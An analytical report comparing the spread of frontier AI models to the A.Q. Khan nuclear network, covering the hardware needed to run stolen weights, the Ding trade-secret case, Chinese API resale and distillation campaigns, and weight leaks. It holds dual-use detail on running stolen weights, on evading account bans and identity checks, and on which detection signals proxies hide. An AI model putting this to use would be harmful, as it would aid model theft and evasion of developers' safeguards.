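Montgomery uses one of Kemp's own estimates to argue that Khan's help slowed his customers down. Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, whereas states that developed a simpler type on their own needed two years on average. The simpler type is called subcritical because its rotor stays below the speed at which it would bend and shake violently. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a supercritical design that Urenco had already abandoned. A supercritical machine joins several rotor tubes with flexible bellows and has to accelerate through such speeds without breaking. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler centrifuge to pursue the supercritical design, and Khan then passed the same difficulties on to Iran and Libya. Because these countries needed similar parts, intelligence services also learned what to look for.

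The gap between six years and two is striking, but it comes from comparing a harder machine with an easier one. Montgomery also observes that the states that seek help are often those least able to use it, so they might have been slow in any case. Separating the effect of the help from the weakness of the buyer would take many more examples than exist, as Montgomery cites a count of only fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002. North Korea also fits his argument poorly, because it chose the better P2 design and was soon making the parts itself.

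Kemp and Montgomery both see some use for controls on supply. Jenkins stresses that Kemp does not want to abolish them, because they force states to solve problems on their own and can keep those states from building high-performance machines. The Libyan order fits this view, because Libya wanted the advanced P2 and could not make the rotors that the network failed to supply. Controls work best against buyers who want the best equipment and are least able to replace missing parts.

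### What a holder of weights still needs

Model weights already contain the results of their developer's skill. A centrifuge drawing helps a buyer build a machine, but weights are closer to the finished machine, and every copy works as well as the original. Libya would have had to assemble thousands of centrifuges, balance them and connect them in cascades, while someone who obtains a model's weights has to load a file onto suitable computers. In Montgomery's terms, most of the difficulty of adoption disappears once the buyer has access.

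The buyer does still need hardware. Large models run on accelerators, chips designed for this kind of calculation, and for speed the whole model should fit in their memory. Some memory has to stay free for the text the model is working on. The number of chips is therefore

chips = file size ÷ (memory per chip × share available for weights), rounded up

For the one-terabyte example model, with a fifth of the memory kept free, three generations of Nvidia chips give these results:

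| Chip | Memory | Chips for the weights alone | Chips with a fifth kept free | Standard eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 13 | 16 | 2 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These numbers are below the few dozen chips that Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024, mainly because newer chips have more memory. A buyer could manage with eight H100s, or one server, by storing each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. At the $50,000 per chip that one smuggler reportedly charged, sixteen H100s would cost $800,000, less than 1 per cent of the lower price reported for Khan's Libyan order. That pays for one running copy, which can serve many users but not millions. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a buyer uses stolen weights, but they are unlikely to stop a government or a sizeable company from using the weights at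 all.

Serving software, which loads the weights and handles users' requests, is a smaller obstacle. Free programs such as vLLM do this for the common types of open-weight model. A stolen closed model could be harder to run if its developer never published the design, because the file would contain the numbers but not the code that specifies how to combine them. A thief who can reach the weights may well be able to take that code too. Without it, the buyer needs engineers who can reconstruct it.

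Adapting the model takes more skill than running it, and usually more memory, because fine-tuning also has to store corrections to the weights. Keeping it up to date is harder still, because the stolen copy doesn't get the developer's later improvements. A buyer who wants the next model has to steal again or learn to train one.

Few people can do that at the frontier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter, though the figure could range from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one counts. Much of their work starts on modest equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one.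 People who have run large experiments have a better sense of which ideas will still work at scale, and that sense is probably the closest thing in AI to a centrifuge engineer's feel for a rotor.

This know-how may not stay scarce. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects the balance between human and AI researchers to shift substantially within several years. A buyer can already ask a capable model to write serving code or find a fault in it, instead of hiring an engineer who has done it before. If models can also decide which experiments are worth running, the skill of training a model will be in a file that people can copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument would not hold for such a skill, because it depends on skill residing in people, who retire, forget and can teach only a few others at a time.

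### The Ding case

For now, training know-how moves with documents and people, and Linwei Ding's case involved both. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, in spring 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

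According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, the files Ding took covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They contained information about how to build and run the machines that produce model weights, but the department's list does not include the weights themselves.

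The Justice Department refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, while prosecutors told the court that he transferred 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages. The larger figure probably covers everything he copied, including pages without trade secrets.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. He may have exaggerated, but the claim was about himself as well as his files, which suggests that he expected investors to pay for someone who could use the documents.

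Prosecutors charged him with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secret. To prove economic espionage, they had to show that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts.

On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage charges but left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The dates were decisive because prosecutors had argued at trial that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge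 as writing that even this later evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Ding faced up to ten years in prison for each theft count. On 1 September he was sentenced to one year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay Google just over $189,000 in restitution for its losses, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). That article puts his fine at $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts it at $2,500.

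ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had given it seed money, and on three related companies. The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft, but no court has tried the companies. China's commerce ministry rejected the sanctions and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

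### What other cases add

In a second American case, a man working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. The secrets concerned chips rather than AI models, but they too were know-how in the form of files.

Disputes between AI laboratories have mostly gone to civil courts, where the accuser is a competitor. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before he was due to join OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. Such complaints show what a company fears losing, but they give only one side's account, and a company may also sue to discourage other employees from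 leaving.

The Ding verdict proves that an engineer could take a large amount of training know-how out of a leading AI company over about a year. The jury could convict him of theft without deciding whether his plan would have worked, so the verdict leaves open whether the files were enough to build a supercomputer. A handful of prosecutions also cannot show how common such thefts are, because more careful thieves might never come to trial. Ding left copies in a cloud account under his own name on his employer's service. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, observe that a defendant's incompetence can also weaken the proof that he meant to help a foreign government.

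Courts also see little of the know-how that moves legally. California generally does not let employers enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one laboratory and immediately start at another. Although taking files may be a crime, remembering which experiments failed usually isn't, and that memory could be more useful than the documents to a laboratory that already has the chips.

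## The resale of model access and large-scale distillation

A company can train its own model on the answers a rival's model gives, even if it cannot hire the rival's researchers or steal the model's weights. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not sell commercial access in China, and OpenAI does not accept direct connections to its interface from there. Chinese users therefore get many of these models' answers through middlemen.

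Researchers who study the middlemen's shops, prices and software find a market with a great many ordinary customers. Developers and American agencies, who study the requests that reach the models, describe organised campaigns by a few Chinese laboratories. Both descriptions can be true, but it is hard to tell how much of the traffic comes from ordinary customers and how much from the campaigns.

### How the resale market works

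A transfer station receives a customer's request on a server outside China, forwards it through one of its own accounts and returns the answer. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), by a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, gives the fullest description of the trade. It describes a chain in which most participants run only one or two links and rarely deal with the rest.

Account suppliers register or acquire accounts in bulk, using phone numbers and foreign payment methods sold by other businesses. Transfer station operators spread their customers' requests over these accounts and replace any that developers close. Storefronts sell the access in small amounts on Chinese marketplaces such as Taobao and Xianyu. The customers are professors, students, programmers and companies that build the access into their own products. They pay in yuan through everyday payment apps.

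These resellers operate largely in the open. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes about six of them in one Beijing office building. China requires AI services to register, but Qian finds that most small transfer stations don't and go unpunished. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that CloseAI, one of the larger stations, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses.

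CNAS also found that the leading storefront for Claude access had completed more than 50,000 sales. This figure shows steady demand but is a poor measure of volume, because one sale could be a few cents' worth of queries or a month's supply.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Germany's CISPA research centre, measured academics' demand for unofficial access to language models. The team first examined the code accompanying papers at two conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that called commercial language models, 21 of which used at least one unofficial proxy. Searching for the same server addresses elsewhere brought the total to 17 proxy services in the code of 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some American models are unavailable.

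To locate the servers, CNAS searched the internet for two free programs, One-API and New-API, which manage pools of accounts. Eleven of the 17 services ran on software of this kind. Compared with similar tools, both programs turned up unusually often in Hong Kong and Singapore, so CNAS concludes that the two cities are probably hubs for the trade. But Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, points out that the programs also have legitimate uses. A Chinese developer who rents a server abroad for any purpose might well choose a nearby city and familiar Chinese software, so the scan probably counted some legitimate installations.

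Singapore's role resembles the one Dubai played in the Libyan centrifuge order. However, Khan's associates needed Dubai's port and warehouses, while an operator who has to leave Singapore only needs to rent a server somewhere else.

### Why the access is so cheap

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Qian reports that transfer stations usually charge about one yuan for tokens that officially cost one dollar. At the exchange rate of September 2026, about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of roughly 85 per cent. She puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 per cent.

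Chinese developers call the business model "one fish, three meals", because the operator can profit from the same customer in three ways.

An operator can resell access obtained for less than the official price. Some of it comes from free trial credits, unused allowances, educational discounts or flat-rate subscriptions shared among many customers. Suppose a hypothetical $200 subscription allows queries that would cost $2,000 at the price per token. An operator who resells them all at 15 per cent of that price collects $300 and keeps $100. Accounts bought with stolen credit cards cost the operator almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how common they are. Willison summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found similar practices, though the investigation's main source was a single thread on a Chinese-language forum.

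The operator can also cheat the customer by sending the request to a cheaper model or by charging for more tokens than the task needed. Extra tokens are not always a sign of fraud, because the model may have to process all the earlier text again at full price when a proxy switches accounts mid-conversation.

Finally, the operator can log the questions and answers and sell them. Programmers' conversations with a model are especially useful for training because they contain real tasks, long chains of attempted solutions and often a sign of which attempt worked. Qian suspects that only log sales can explain the lowest prices, which are 5 or 10 per cent of the official rate, and several Chinese developers have said that the real profit comes from the logs. Culpium's *AI Flash Boys, Pulling Wool, and China's Fight to Catch the US* describes operators who reuse saved answers for later customers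 and can train their own models on them.

The evidence for log sales is thinner than for the other two sources of profit. Qian writes that systematic sales remain unverified, although later in the article she says that the data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". She points to collections of Claude's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but nobody knows where they came from. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) treats log sales as established, but it relies on Qian's article, so it isn't independent confirmation. Low prices don't prove that logs are sold either, since stolen cards or substituted models could also explain them.

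### What customers receive

Zhang and colleagues tested whether proxies deliver the models they advertise. They chose three popular services from the 17 and, between September and December 2025, put the same questions to eight models through each proxy and through the official service. The largest gap was on a set of medical examination questions, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 per cent correctly through the official service but about 37 per cent through the proxies.

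This result supports a narrower claim than Qian's, which is that model swapping was widespread among 17 proxies. The researchers measured only three, and the poor medical scores probably did not come from a swap. The researchers also used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models, and the supposed Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three proxies. They suspect that the operators had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering, which saves money.

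Eleven of the 24 proxy-model combinations failed the fingerprint test. When the researchers tried the method on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly flagged honest services about 3 per cent of the time, so 24 tests should produce fewer than one false alarm. The closest match was a weaker model than the customer had ordered in six of the eleven cases, a stronger or newer one in four, and a dated version of the same model in one.

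Some of the matches may also be wrong. Two proxies' versions of GPT-5 most resembled a small Chinese open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small would be unlikely to come that close. The audit is good evidence that these proxies often changed what they sold, but weaker evidence of what they substituted.

A laboratory that buys Claude's answers for training runs the same risk as any other customer, but it can test the answers itself, which Khan's buyers struggled to do with second-hand centrifuge parts. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies already evaluate the quality of what they collect, mainly to check whether a developer has tampered with it.

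Customers who discover a fraud have almost no protection. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper. Closures on this scale achieve little because resellers are so easy to replace.

### Identity checks and hijacked accounts

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from its services if they are more than half owned by firms based in China or other unsupported countries, no matter where the companies themselves operate. In April 2026 it began asking selected users for a government identity document and a live photograph of themselves.

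Qian argues that each new barrier creates business for people who can get customers past it. In her account, the identity checks encouraged a trade in other people's identities, including those of people in poor countries. The people whose identities are sold may later find that criminals have used their faces to open bank accounts or apply for loans, so controlling access can harm people who have never used the model.

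Her evidence shows that such suppliers exist, but not that the checks have failed. She relied partly on informal conversations and wrote soon after Anthropic introduced the photographs. If the checks hurt the trade, resale prices should rise and stay up, but nobody has published a price series that would show this. The effect also depends on how long an account lasts. If a false identity cost $30, again an invented figure, an operator would pay about $1 a day for an account that lasted a month, but $30 a day for one that Anthropic closed within 24 hours.

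Criminals can take over other people's accounts instead of opening their own. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, noted a marked increase in such hijacking in 2026, according to IT之家. Besides the trade in stolen logins, some groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models at the victim's expense. Hackers previously used this method to mine cryptocurrency. Hultquist says buyers want the access for extortion, espionage and cyberattacks, which sets them apart from the students and programmers who use transfer stations.

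The owner of a hijacked account gets the bill and so has a reason to notice the theft. But Hultquist observes that many companies have only just begun to use AI and don't know how much use to expect, so a sudden jump can look like staff using it more. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on its cloud. Customers used the service to make sexual deepfakes. CNAS notes that the defendants Microsoft named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

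### How answers feed training

After a model's initial training, its developer refines it on a smaller amount of better material. In supervised fine-tuning, one of the main methods, the model learns to imitate good answers. Training raises the probability that the model will produce each successive token of an example answer, until the model tends to write similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries to solve problems and receives a reward when it succeeds.

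CNAS describes four ways in which a stronger model can help:

- It can write new exercises and solutions for the weaker model to study.
- It can set out its reasoning step by step, so that the weaker model learns the method as well as the result.
- It can remove errors and duplicates from existing training data.
- It can grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Grading is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve copying answers. Checking simple arithmetic doesn't require a powerful model, but judging whether a program still works after a complete rewrite in another language requires a very capable one. A laboratory without such a model could use Claude.

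The laboratory gets better results on the kinds of task it asked Claude about, but it still does not learn how the developer trained Claude. When the developer improves Claude, the laboratory has to collect answers again.

### The companies' accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

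Anthropic sent two senators a letter about Alibaba in June. According to a report carried by Euronext (2026), the alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June.

| Accused by Anthropic | When it made the accusation | Exchanges with Claude | What they were for, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewriting politically sensitive answers |
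| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and reasoning |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the first three companies through IP addresses, request metadata, and shared infrastructure. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had sometimes seen the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was under way and could compare it with MiniMax's announced plans. When Anthropic released a new model, almost half of the MiniMax traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

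The Alibaba figures show why individual accounts can look harmless. Almost 25,000 accounts produced 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, or about 26 per account per day. A programmer could easily reach that number in a morning. Iraq's small purchases of nuclear equipment from many suppliers were inconspicuous for the same reason.

Anthropic's counts may include ordinary use. Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, but it does not explain how it separated the two when counting. Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House, which issued a similar warning in April, wrongly treat the proxies as something a few laboratories designed, when most proxy users just want a better model.

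Even traffic that Anthropic correctly traces to a laboratory may be unrelated to distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to develop its own software. This would break Anthropic's rules, but writing a program with Claude's help is different from training a model on its answers. One would also expect keen programmers to switch to the newest model within a day.

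Some of the requests are harder to explain innocently. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts were used to ask Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade work against set criteria, which are much more useful tasks for training a model than for everyday programming. For DeepSeek, Anthropic's description of the requests' content is stronger evidence than their number, which was the smallest of the four.

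### The September advisory and the replies

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic on 8 September 2026, when they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of the answers DeepSeek collected.

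Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions after the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and said China's progress came from its own work.

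China's commerce ministry had already given a longer answer in the summer, when American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry says the accusations lack evidence and that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. It adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

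The last point doesn't address the complaint. American officials accept distillation as a normal technique but object to unauthorised access, and a company that publishes a model's weights often permits others to learn from it. The ministry's point about timing is stronger, but it rebuts only the claim that a laboratory copied the latest American model, because a laboratory can learn from an older model for months while it prepares its own.

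### Who can see a campaign

CNAS sorts the signs of distillation into four kinds, and a transfer station hides some kinds more than others. The "host" here is the company that runs the model for the customer, either the model's developer or a cloud provider.

| Signal | What it covers | What the host sees when the request comes through a transfer station |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the request asks for, and the answer | The actual request and answer |
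| Identity | Account, access key, payment method, billing address | The reseller's account |
| Network | Internet address and location | The reseller's server |
| Behaviour | Volume, repetition and timing | A mixture of many customers' habits |

A transfer station cannot hide the prompt, because the model needs it as input to answer. But a single prompt rarely proves anything. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might want. Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations of that prompt arrive from hundreds of accounts.

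A developer sees all four signals when customers come to it directly. When they use Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon sees the signals instead, and it promises customers not to share their questions and answers with the model's developer. Anthropic may then see little or nothing of a campaign against its model. Commercial routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to many different models, split the information further. The routing service knows who its customer is, but the host sees only the routing service, which has no obligation to identify the customer. If a laboratory runs its own routing software, no outside company has this information.

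The operator of a transfer station may know more than anyone else about who its users are and what they ask, but it makes money by hiding this from the host. Some operators only sell logins and see very little of this information.

The four signals also depend on somebody querying the model in order to distill it. A laboratory that buys logs sends no requests and instead gets copies of conversations that students and programmers had for their own purposes. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judges that direct collection is fairly easy to stop but that the purchase of other people's conversations is much harder to stop. If log sales are common, Anthropic's figures could miss a large part of the trade, even though they also include some ordinary use.

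### Do the advisory's dates fit?

The NSA, CISA and FBI published no requests or account records, so outsiders can check little except whether the agencies' claims are possible. One claim is impossible as written. The agencies state that DeepSeek collected material from a list of American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither of those two models could have helped to train R1, which DeepSeek unveiled in January 2025, as Recorded Future (2025) notes. The GPT-5 version in Zhang and colleagues' audit is dated 7 August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September.

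The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek kept updating both, and NIST, the US standards agency, has evaluated the later versions R1-0528 and V3.1. GPT-5 could have contributed to a late version of V3, but not to R1-0528, whose name suggests a date of 28 May, before GPT-5 came out. This reading also doesn't explain the agencies' own end date of mid-2025. Perhaps they listed every American model that DeepSeek had ever queried and attached the list to its two best-known products.

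Other entries also suggest hasty editing. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so its presence isn't evidence of unauthorised access. These errors make the advisory an unreliable source on which American model was distilled into which Chinese one, though they don't show that the campaigns were imaginary.

The claim about Kimi K3 is harder to judge. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and said that it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in a post that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). The agencies repeated the accusation in September.

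*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for the claims, and that some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. Shopifreaks (2026) summarises a common objection, that Fable 5 had been public only since 1 July, which left about two weeks to collect its answers and train an extremely large model.

But Fable 5 was also available before 1 July. The US government restricted it on 12 June, two days after the date of Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Anthropic then disabled it, and Uren reports that the restrictions ended on 30 June. Moonshot could therefore have collected answers before 12 June as well as after the model returned. Either period would have been far too late to shape the first and longest stage of K3's training,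 but a laboratory can add new examples during the final refinement. Given these dates, Fable could have improved K3 at the end of training but is unlikely to account for most of what K3 can do.

### The accusers' interests and the unmeasured gain

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants the government to act against them. In its letter about Alibaba, it asked for penalties, continued controls on chip exports and clearer rules for sharing information with other developers. It had also just filed to go public. In February Anthropic, which already favoured export controls, had argued that Chinese progress owed much to distillation and so was not evidence that the controls were failing.

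The accusation could also hurt Anthropic, however. If rivals can copy a company's product through fake accounts, investors may doubt how long its lead will last, and Fortune (2026) raised this question after the Alibaba letter. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity on their own systems, which provides some corroboration, though all three companies would benefit from action against cheaper Chinese competitors. The US government also has a stake, as a rival of China. Anthropic knows best what happened on its servers, but it knows much less about what the Chinese laboratories did with the answers.

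Nobody has measured how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. A direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled material. CNAS points out that outside researchers have neither the companies' original models nor their training data, and that a full-scale experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research group, has made limited measurements on publicly available distilled models and found improvements on particular tests. These results confirm that distillation can work, but they do not show how much it added to DeepSeek's or Alibaba's best models.

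CNAS tries to fill the gap by pointing to the amount of material. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that, even divided among three companies, this would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1's supervised fine-tuning. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure.

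But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. At Lambert's implied rate of roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it would have received between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens from Claude, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set. DeepSeek may have collected much more from other developers. The comparison works better for MiniMax, whose exchanges would total well over 100 billion tokens, although many of those could be code that Claude reprocessed with each request.

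Other comparisons are just as ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, since worked solutions in those subjects are easier to copy, but CNAS accepts that the companies may have put more effort into skills they can sell. It cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". His remark suggests that some people inside the industry consider distillation important, but it does not show how much any one company depends on it.

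CNAS then argues that, for companies this well funded and fiercely competitive, distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it were not worthwhile. The likely cost of the queries weakens this argument. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would contain 270 to 720 billion tokens. If every token were billed at $10 per million, the official price of GPT-5's output in Zhang and colleagues' audit, the total would be $2.7 million to $7.2 million. A transfer station's discount of 70 to 90 per cent would reduce it to between $0.3 million and $2.2 million. Claude's prices differ, but a company that spends hundreds of millions on training could easily risk that much on something that helps only a little.

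Alibaba's American shares fell by over 3 per cent on the news of Anthropic's letter, and its shareholders lost far more than the queries could plausibly have cost. If Alibaba's managers approved the campaign and foresaw the risk of such a loss, they must have expected to gain a good deal. They may also have assumed that nobody would trace the accounts.

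## Stolen weights, underground AI services and models with safeguards removed

A thief who copied a model's weights would have the model itself and could keep it, whereas distillation produces only an imitation and a resold login works only until the provider closes the account. By December 2026 no developer, court or government had publicly confirmed the theft or sale of a leading model's weights. Underground sellers offer many AI services, but those that researchers have examined were mostly ordinary models sold under menacing names. Capable models without safeguards are also free for anyone to download.

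### Leaks and thefts

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread faster than Meta could ask websites to remove them. In July Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2.

In January 2024, an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and did suspiciously well on tests. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He said an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it.

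Both leaks seem to have started with someone who had legitimate access. By contrast, outsiders broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures. The company confirmed the break-in in October 2022, and its image models were soon circulating as a free download. Enthusiasts fine-tuned them and merged them with other models, so many later image models descended from the stolen ones. None of these leaked models was the best of its time, and the people who passed them on don't seem to have asked for money.

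The thieves who broke into Mistral in May 2026 wanted money. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that a group called TeamPCP planted password-stealing software in a free programming package with more than 177 million weekly downloads. The group took about 450 of Mistral's code repositories and put the five gigabytes of files up for sale at $25,000 or a reasonable offer. It promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week. Mistral admitted that the intruders had got into a code management system, but said they had not reached its core repositories, hosted services or research environments.

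The files came from software for training and running models, and neither the sellers' description nor Mistral's statement mentions weights. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an incident record with an AI-written summary, also lists training data. The files total five gigabytes, half a per cent of the size of the one-terabyte example model. At half a byte per parameter, that is enough for a small model of ten billion parameters but not for a leading one. In September someone again claimed to be selling Mistral's complete source code. Mistral denied the claim and said an investigation had found no evidence of a break-in, according to a news summary in Toolradar's *Mistral AI in the Media*.

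In a bolder claim, the anonymous Hugging Face user burner22 describes *numbat* as a snapshot of an unreleased Anthropic model, taken partway through training. The complete file would be 7.72 terabytes in 772 pieces, but the page lists only the first, with a promise that the rest will follow. Nobody can run the model from one piece, so the most obvious test of the claim is impossible.

The uploader's arguments that the file is genuine are weak. According to the page, the codename "numbat" had already appeared in March 2026 in leaked source code for Claude Code, so anyone could have borrowed it. The file sizes and number formats are consistent with one another, but a short program could fill a well-formed file with random numbers. An expert might look for patterns that training leaves in the weights, though a forger could copy those from an open-weight model. The page showed 5,846 downloads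 in a month, which is evidence only of curiosity. Even if the model were genuine and complete, a user would need 34 of Nvidia's B300 chips to run it with a fifth of their memory free.

### Are stolen weights for sale on hidden forums?

Known incidents don't support the claim in some industry papers that criminals trade stolen frontier weights on hidden forums. The weights that leaked were free, the Mistral files on sale were code, and the cheap "access" to leading models that sellers advertise consists of logins. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a review by the American security company ReliaQuest, describes a wide range of goods, from discounted accounts to deepfake software, but mentions no stolen weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports no observed direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the state-backed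 hacking groups it tracked.

A secret theft could still have taken place. A government that stole a model would want to keep it to itself, and a private sale between people who trusted each other would leave no advertisement. Google could also have missed an insider or a group it wasn't tracking. But the claim is only about trade on forums. Researchers read those forums closely and have found plenty of other AI goods there, so a regular trade in frontier weights should have left some trace.

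Weights would also be awkward to sell to a stranger. Buyers want to inspect expensive goods before they pay, but a seller who hands over the file has nothing left to sell. The seller could instead let the buyer question the model. This proves little if the developer already sells access to the model, because the seller could secretly pass the questions to the developer's service. Answers from an unreleased model would be more convincing, provided they were clearly better than those from any model the buyer could already use.

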